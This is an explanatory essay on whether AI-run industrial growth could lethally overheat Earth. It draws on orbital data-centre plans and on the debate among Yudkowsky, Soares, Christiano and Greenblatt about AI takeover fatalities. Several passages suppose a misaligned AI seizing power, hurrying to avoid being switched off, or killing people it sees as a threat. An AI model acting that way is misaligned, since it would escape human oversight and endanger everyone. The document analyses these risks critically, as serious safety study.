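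Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely worked out how long it would take to build something like a Dyson swarm. It identifies only one public analysis that makes explicit assumptions about AI labour, Binder's design for a simple solar power system that robots could double in weeks. Even if Binder is right about the doubling time, a whole industry has to copy much more than its power supply.

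The speed of growth also affects how much the planet would warm before the AI left. By the time power use reached 19,000 TW, the surface would have warmed by more than 5 °C if power had doubled every year, but by only about 0.6 °C if it had doubled every month, because the oceans would have had little time to absorb heat. About four more months of monthly doubling on Earth would raise the warming to 12 °C, so people would be safe only if the AI promptly moved its growth off the planet.

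### When haste would pay

A patient AI would lose almost nothing by waiting. The Sun should shine for about another five billion years, so a five-year delay would waste about a billionth of its remaining energy. For an AI that valued each year's computing 5% less than the previous year's, the same delay would reduce the total value of its future computing by 23%. Nobody knows how much a future AI would discount later computing.

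Even a patient AI might heat Earth for a gain of a billionth if doing so sacrificed nothing it cared about. It would lose little by sparing the planet, but it would still need a reason to do so. That reason could be the damage heat would do to its own equipment, a bargain with someone else, or some slight concern for people.

Rivalry makes even a few days valuable. If industry doubled every eight days, a five-day lead would give one side about 1.5 times as much industry as the other, which could decide a war. The gap would be larger if one side limited its power use on Earth before either could build much in space. A country or an AI that stopped at 600 TW would have one thirty-second of the power of a rival that went on to 19,000 TW.

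*The industrial explosion* predicts huge incentives to push for robot-driven growth even without a war, because cheap robot labour could relieve hunger and disease and make everyone rich. That is a good reason for the first doublings but a poor one for continuing to 19,000 TW, when the heat would threaten the people the growth was meant to help.

The online estimate assumes that rivals will have made peace by the time anyone can boil an ocean, because better technology will help them negotiate and keep their promises. A treaty on waste heat would be easy to police, since satellites would detect thousands of terawatts of infrared. But the rivals would have to sign it while growth was still slow enough for them to negotiate.

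Fear of being stopped could also make an AI hurry, though this motive is weaker than it first appears. An AI that controlled thousands of terawatts would already run hundreds of times as much industry as humanity does today, so people would have little chance of switching it off. Other AIs could still threaten it. Forethought judges that, compared with data centres on the ground, those in orbit would be much harder to steal from but easier to destroy, because anyone with anti-satellite weapons can see and shoot at them. An AI that expected an attack might prefer to keep its computers underground on Earth and accept the heat.

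### Orbital data centres in 2025 and 2026

Companies have started to test whether AI computing can be done in space. They are doing this to get constant sunlight and to avoid the grid-connection queues and local opposition that delay building on the ground, not because of a planetary heat limit.

The AI computers launched into orbit so far are tiny. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a 60 kg satellite with one NVIDIA H100 chip in November 2025 and trained a small AI model on it, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. Forethought says China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run an Alibaba model in orbit.

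On 1 October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its own AI chips. WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that the chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time before overheating, and that the radiators are among the heaviest parts. According to Newcomer's *The New Space Race*, the same rocket carried a Cowboy Space satellite that will try to beam solar power to Earth with a laser, which would add heat to the planet.

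The plans are far larger. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission approved up to one million of SpaceX's Starmind satellites, and the company hopes to launch the first in the third quarter of 2027, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026). WXXI News had reported that SpaceX would start no earlier than 2028.

Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* puts the average computing power at 175 kilowatts per satellite, or 175 GW in total, about three times the average draw of the world's data centres in 2025. The licence requires SpaceX to launch a tenth of the satellites by 2035 and all of them by November 2040. The design has changed quickly. In July, Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) gave the total as 120 GW, which matches the 120-kilowatt satellite described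 in RCR Wireless' *The data center in space is a gamble on five numbers* (2026).

SpaceX has built almost none of what it plans. If each satellite lasted five years, keeping 175 GW in orbit would require launching 35 GW a year. Forethought estimated in May 2026 that the existing limit of 145 launches a year for Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, would allow only about 0.5 GW a year.

### Radiators and costs

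Computers in space can lose heat only by radiation, because a vacuum carries none away, and critics often say this makes them impossible to cool. Independent estimates of the radiator area needed are surprisingly close. Forethought calculates how much heat a flat, white-painted panel can radiate from both sides, after allowing for the sunlight and infrared it absorbs.

| Estimate | Heat shed per m² of panel | Radiator area per megawatt |
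|---|---|---|
| Forethought, panel at 20 °C | 633 W | 1,580 m² |
| Forethought, panel at 40 °C | 866 W | 1,155 m² |
| SpaceWar, best case | 780 W | 1,280 m² |

By Forethought's figures, a 175-kilowatt satellite would need 200–280 m² of radiator, roughly the size of a tennis court. Forethought considers this manageable, while SpaceWar, a space news site, regards a similar figure as evidence against orbital data centres.

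Estimates differ on how heavy and expensive the radiators would be. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought thinks that thin carbon-fibre panels could shed 175–360 watts per kilogram, which would reduce cooling to 2–5% of the total cost. Engineers have tested promising materials on the ground, but nobody has flown radiators like these at that scale. In the most pessimistic estimates Forethought found, radiators make up 60% of a satellite's mass.

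Launch prices matter more. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has claimed that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Forethought expects orbital data centres to cost the same as those on the ground once launch prices fall from roughly $1,500 per kilogram to about $100, which it says could happen in three to five years if Starship's development stays on track. If AI doesn't transform the economy, it doubts that orbital data centres will hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030, though they could host most new capacity during the 2030s. BCG, a consultancy, is more doubtful. It estimates that an orbital data centre now costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as one on the ground, and thinks orbit is unlikely to compete on price even if the technology works at scale within five to ten years.

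If Forethought is right, computing could begin to move off Earth while humanity's energy use is still hundreds of times below the lethal level. An AI would then have much less reason to overheat the planet to run its computers.

### How much heat would still reach Earth

Zhu and Zhu describe computing in space as a "thermal quarantine zone", but they point out that each launch first adds heat to Earth. Starship burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant, roughly a fifth of it methane, to lift 150 tonnes. That releases about 330 million joules for each kilogram put in orbit. Forethought's conservative design needs about 44 kg per kilowatt of computing, so the launch releases as much heat as the computer does in five and a half months, or less than a tenth of what the computer releases over a five-year life.

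Computing in low orbit would still heat Earth, however. From a few hundred kilometres up, Earth fills a large part of the sky, and by the geometry in Forethought's formula about a quarter of the infrared from a satellite's panels would hit the planet. The solar panels give off heat too, because they turn only about a fifth of the sunlight into electricity. For each joule used for computing, the satellite would absorb roughly five joules of sunlight and send more than one joule of heat to Earth. A nuclear-powered data centre on the ground would release about three joules of heat for the same computing.

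For Starmind, this comes to only about 0.2 TW. But about 5,700 TW of computing in low orbit would send Earth the 7,100 TW needed for 12 °C of warming. To escape Earth's heat limit, an AI would have to put its computers much further away. At the Moon's distance, less than a ten-thousandth of their heat would reach Earth.

Factories would be harder to move into space than computers. Every satellite launched so far was built on Earth, from metal mined and chips made here, and orbital data centres would be too. In Binder's model of a robot economy, robots and chips make up only a small share of output, so most of the heat would come from industry that no one has yet tried to run in space.

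## The boiling-oceans scenario and its critics

An AI-run industry could physically overheat Earth, and the best-known critics of the boiling-oceans scenario mostly accept this. They doubt that an AI in control of such an industry would care so little about people as to let them die. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research guesses that if AIs took over, industrial growth would have about a 25% chance of killing a large share of humanity, whether through heat or in some other way.

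### Freitas's heat limit for tiny machines

An early version of the idea concerned microscopic robots. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, asked how many of them could work on Earth at once without upsetting the climate. He took the most heat that humanity could safely release to be about 10¹⁵ watts, or 1,000 TW, and called this "a fairly liberal estimate". The rest of his calculation is short:

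1. Working nanorobots typically release about 10 million watts per cubic metre of machinery.
2. At that density, 1,000 TW allows 100 million cubic metres of them, with a mass of about 100 billion kilograms.
3. Ten billion people could therefore have about 10 kg of working nanorobots each, releasing 100 kilowatts. That is about 40 times the average person's energy use today.

Freitas did not derive his 1,000 TW limit from a climate model. That much power would eventually warm the planet by about 1.7 °C, at a rate of 1 °C per 600 TW. His limit is therefore a threshold for serious damage to the climate, and lethal heat would take about seven times as much power. He also mentions speculation that 2,000 TW might melt the polar ice caps, but this would warm the planet by about 3.4 °C, well short of the 7–13 °C at which Antarctica could lose all its ice.

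Freitas thinks giant sunshades would not raise the limit, partly because they would deprive plants of light. This reason applies only to someone who wants to keep the plants alive.

A year later, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) applied the same reasoning to a feared accident in which self-copying nanorobots eat the living world and turn it into more of themselves. In this scenario, heat helps to protect people. Freitas assumes that building each kilogram of robot releases about 100 million joules, and he calculates that the last stage would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. Released over 20 months, this heat would warm the planet by about 4 °C. If the robots finished in 12 days, the surface would reach 100 °C and living things would boil, which could make them much harder for the robots to digest. Robots that copied themselves quickly would also be easy to detect by their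 heat.

Freitas's temperature estimates omit both the greenhouse effect and the heat that the oceans absorb. The two omissions nearly cancel in the 20-month case, for which the two-layer ocean model gives about 3.5 °C. The 12-day figure is far too high for the sea, whose upper layer would warm by only about 4 °C even if it absorbed all the heat. But nearly all the biomass that the robots would consume is on land, where the air could become lethally hot.

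The protection also depends on the robots wasting energy. If they released a thousand times less heat per kilogram, the last stage could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything, although Freitas knew of no design that efficient. Peter McCluskey objected that the heat limit should depend on the least energy needed to disable living things. Robots that only had to kill the organisms around them could spread about ten times as fast as Freitas's analysis suggests.

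"Boiling the oceans" later became a stock phrase in online discussions of AI, often with no calculation behind it. In one discussion, someone asked what model the phrase came from. One participant thought fusion could supply enough energy but knew of no published source. Another started from figures close to Freitas's, 16 kg of nanorobots for each of ten billion people, and guessed that literally boiling the oceans would take about a hundred times as much heat as those nanorobots would produce. That comes to 160,000 TW, which is more than enough to start a runaway greenhouse effect but would still take centuries to evaporate the water.

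### What the book uses heat for

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI whose fusion plants run so hot that the oceans boil. The scenario illustrates what might happen to people after a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, takes control. It does little to support the book's main claim that such an AI would have no use for people and would not care about them in the right way.

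*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes both parts of that claim without mentioning heat. It states, "Happy, healthy, free people aren’t the most efficient solution to almost any problem." Its evidence comes from narrow tasks. A human and an AI playing chess together beat a human alone but lose to an AI alone, and doctors who use AI to make a diagnosis often do worse than the AI does without them. These examples are reasonable evidence that people would stop being useful as workers, but they can't show what an AI would do with people it no longer needed.

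If the physics of waste heat turned out to be wrong, Yudkowsky and Soares could replace the boiling oceans with another illustration, such as an AI blocking the sunlight or taking the farmland. Even a correct calculation of how many terawatts would boil the sea would not show whether an AI would want to use that much power.

The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the book as reaching "new heights of unambivalence" and reports that the authors' institute believes the public is tired of carefully hedged warnings. Kraus (2025), in the Lawfare review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the book's case as unproven.

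The idea of literally boiling oceans is mostly fanciful, since evaporating the water would take thousands of years near the runaway threshold. That is not a reason to reject the whole scenario, because far less heat could kill billions of people.

Other physical objections are stronger. Growth might stop long before energy use reached 7,100 TW, or nobody might ever build the fusion plants or other new sources needed to supply that much. In either case, people would be safe from waste heat no matter what the AI wanted. Objections about motive instead assume the AI could get all the power it needed, and give reasons why it might choose to limit its use.

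### Whether indifference would be enough to kill people

Soares (2023) set out the basic argument two years before the book, in *But why would the AI kill us?* He asks why an AI that cares nothing for people either way wouldn't leave them alone, and gives several reasons. Living things contain energy that the AI could burn. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a rival, so killing them would be easier than guarding against them.

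In this version people die of cold, or the AI takes them apart. Waste heat plays no role.

The argument about burning living things is the weakest. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. Freitas's estimates for land give the same ratio. But by Freitas's figures, all the living matter on Earth holds only about 10²³ joules, enough to run a 7,100 TW economy for about five months. The deuterium in the sea would give an AI with working fusion millions of times as much energy.

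Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), replied in a comment below the essay. He agreed that an AI growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. He also raised the danger of climate damage from rapid industrial growth, which he thought was both more important and more plausible than the loss of sunlight. But he objected that the AI would give up little by keeping Earth livable. He guessed that doing so would delay it by about a month, and that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources.

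A month is about one sixty-billionth of the Sun's remaining life, so the guess about resources is reasonable if the guess about delay is. Even with a delay of several years, a patient AI would lose only about a billionth of that time.

Christiano argues that when so few resources are needed, even the slightest preference for sparing humanity would decide the matter. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on many things, including the welfare of animals they will never see. He can't think of a plausible account of AI psychology that would make anyone confident an AI didn't care at all.

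In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky responds to the argument that an AI would spare Earth because it would give up so little by doing so. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap in its solar collectors for Earth would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18, which Arnault would refuse.

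The comparison shows that needing few resources to spare humanity doesn't guarantee that an AI would do it. Christiano doesn't claim otherwise, since his argument also requires the AI to care a little. The two examples differ on whether such care can be expected. One rich man turns down nearly every stranger who asks him for money, but people as a whole do pay to protect obscure frogs. Neither example is evidence about how an AI's preferences form, which determines whether it would treat humanity more like the strangers or the frogs.

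A gap in the collectors would also not reduce waste heat. People would have sunlight again but could still die from the heat of machines on the ground, unless the AI limited those machines too.

In the *Transcript* of a question session on the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would have to care only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare people. He adds that an AI that didn't care would get into space slightly sooner by first using up the energy on Earth's surface.

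Christiano thinks an AI takeover has roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and he expects war to be the main reason. If several AIs were fighting, a few days' lead in industry could decide who won, so an AI that spared people might lose everything. He also mentions that an AI might aim to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Moving into space would not achieve that aim, so the argument that letting Earth get hot saves only a little time would no longer apply.

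### Greenblatt's probabilities

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Greenblatt published in 2025 and describes as "pretty low-effort", gives numerical estimates based on these arguments. All the estimates are conditional on misaligned AIs having already seized effectively all power. Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years.

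| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
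| All causes | 25% | 50% of people die on average |

Greenblatt gives no separate figure for heat. Boiling oceans are one of his examples of how industrial expansion could kill people, along with AIs taking apart living things for material or dismantling the planet. His chance of extinction from waste heat, given a takeover, must therefore be below 15%. Someone who put the chance of a takeover at 20% would arrive at an overall chance of less than 3%.

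The estimate for industrial expansion comes from a few multiplications:

1. There is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care a little themselves, or expect someone else to reward them for it, such as aliens they meet later.
2. There is a 20% chance that a slight motive fails to save people. The AIs might be impatient, be locked in an industrial race with each other, or simply never get round to it.
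3. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and works.
4. There is also a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which would overcome most of the obstacles in step 2. And some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all. These possibilities reduce the remaining 30% to about 25%.

The result depends almost entirely on the first number. One commenter on the post accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that AIs would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%. With that figure, the chance in step 3 falls from 70% to about 10%, and industrial expansion would probably kill nearly everyone. The commenter put the chance that an AI would learn such concern in training at only 1%, reasoning that engineers skilled enough to instil it would probably have prevented the takeover too.

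The 85% and 12% estimates are both based on expectations about how minds work rather than measurements, because nobody has observed the settled preferences of a superintelligence.

### Survival in a shelter

An AI that cared slightly about people might not care about their planet. Greenblatt ranks three ways of keeping people alive by the resources they would take. Preserving Earth's environment would take the most, though still probably less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people in a shelter would take less, and scanning their brains and running them as software might take only about a trillionth. An AI with very little concern for people could therefore boil the oceans and destroy the living world while keeping some or all of the people in shelters.

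This is physically possible, at least in terms of energy. If eight billion people each needed 10 kilowatts, mostly for lamps to grow food, their shelters would have to get rid of 80 TW of heat. If the steam outside were at 374 °C, even an ideal refrigerator would need about 1.2 joules of work for each joule it pumped out of a room at 25 °C, and a real one might need two or three times that. In total, the shelters would need about 300 TW, less than 2% of the 19,000 TW that an AI might use on Earth if it let a runaway greenhouse begin. An economy that doubled every year would lose little more than a week of growth by giving up that share.

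The calculation leaves out construction and heat leaking in through the walls. It also assumes that the AI would want to save everyone, which is a much bigger assumption than any it makes about refrigeration. But the result is consistent with Greenblatt's guess that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month.

Greenblatt's death estimates don't measure how bad a takeover would be. If all eight billion people lived in refrigerated shelters, he would count no deaths from industry.

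### Whether people would get the kind of concern they want

Soares replies to Christiano that an AI could care about something resembling humans without caring about the people alive now. He considers this moderately likely, but if the AI replaced humanity with an improved copy, he would count that as killing everyone. He compares such an AI to people with unlimited power over nature. Many would want to preserve wild animals but also remove their suffering, which might make nature very different from what it is now.

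*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops this into a long list of possible outcomes. An AI might grant every wish, in which case humanity would end as soon as someone wished for its destruction. It might decide that all animals count equally as people and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous. Or it might copy human minds into a computer and leave them there, where the first person to learn to control the system would become permanent dictator. The supplement offers these as illustrations, not predictions, and says the most likely outcome is that AIs never care about people in any such way.

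The argument is persuasive about whether people would flourish, but less so about whether they would survive. Very few of the ways to care slightly about people would give them a future they would choose, and an AI's other goals would probably distort whatever concern it had. But several of the listed outcomes leave people alive, at least for a while, including one in which the AI builds them a small habitable world and grants even their cruel wishes. To keep waste heat from killing anyone, an AI would need only a crude preference for leaving human bodies intact and at a safe temperature. That preference would be easier to instill than the values needed for a good future, though someone would still have to succeed in instilling it.

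Much of the dispute therefore comes from the two sides answering different questions. Soares says he has not thought much about whether people might survive in some corner of the universe, because he cares far more about who controls the rest of it. A participant in the same discussion objected that most people care a lot about whether they and their families will be killed, so the prediction of near-certain death should be accurate. Soares replied that his essay covered only completely indifferent AIs. He acknowledged that it could not show everyone would probably die without a further argument that AIs would be indifferent.

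### Whether heat would be the actual cause of death

A reply to Greenblatt that appeared online in 2026 argues that people would fight back desperately rather than wait for the seas to boil, and that either they would win before the AI had a decisive advantage or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. People would die of heat only if the AI had an oddly exact level of concern for them. It would have to care enough to take control without killing them, which would probably take extra effort, but so little that it let billions die as a side effect of its factories.

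The reply concludes that a takeover would usually kill either very few people or nearly everyone, and puts expected deaths after a takeover at about 89%, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. If the objection is right, death is more likely than Greenblatt estimates, but heat is less likely to be the cause.

The timing supports part of this. People would notice thousands of new power stations well before the warming became lethal, so they would have something to resist. An intermediate death toll from heat would also be unlikely to last long in a fast-growing economy. If power use doubled every year, it would take only about nine months to pass through the range in which people might survive in cool regions.

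However, resistance would give an AI a reason to kill people only if that resistance could do some harm, and Greenblatt's estimates start when the AIs already hold effectively all power. Another participant in the discussion of Soares's essay pointed out that such an AI could assign several AI guards to every person, using about as many resources as it takes to keep the person alive. People might then be too weak to be worth exterminating, and the heat could kill them after all. The objection is strongest if the takeover is still incomplete when the industrial boom begins.

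Industrial growth could also kill everyone without lethal heat and without anyone intending it. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a scenario in which no AI seizes power by force. Robots become common from 2027, gain legal rights in some countries and take over nearly all paid work after 2030. They then buy most of what the economy produces and outnumber people as voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it. Pollution that poisons people but doesn't harm machines builds up in some regions, and most of the remaining people starve within a few years of the end of farming.

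The story's dates look far too early. Robots make up perhaps 2% of the humanoid figures in its big cities soon after 2027. Epoch AI's estimate of how far production could rise implies that the world now makes roughly 17,000 humanoid robots a year. At that rate, reaching 2% in a single city of ten million people would take about 12 years. Some of the harm in the story is also intentional, because the machines kill violent protesters "as pests".

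The scenario's mechanism is more plausible than its timetable. In it, ordinary buying and selling leaves people unable to afford land and food, even if no one wants them dead or is indifferent to them. Governments could stop this by protecting farmland, so the scenario requires people to lose political power before they lose their food.

Starvation of this kind would also come before lethal heat in a solar-powered economy. Cropland covers roughly a tenth of the world's land, and solar panels of today's efficiency would generate about 550 TW if they covered all of it. Panels add at most about 1.5 joules of new heat for each joule of electricity, so covering all cropland would add up to about 825 TW of heat and eventually warm the planet by up to 1.4 °C. Most people would have lost their food supply while energy use was still nearly four doublings below 7,100 TW.
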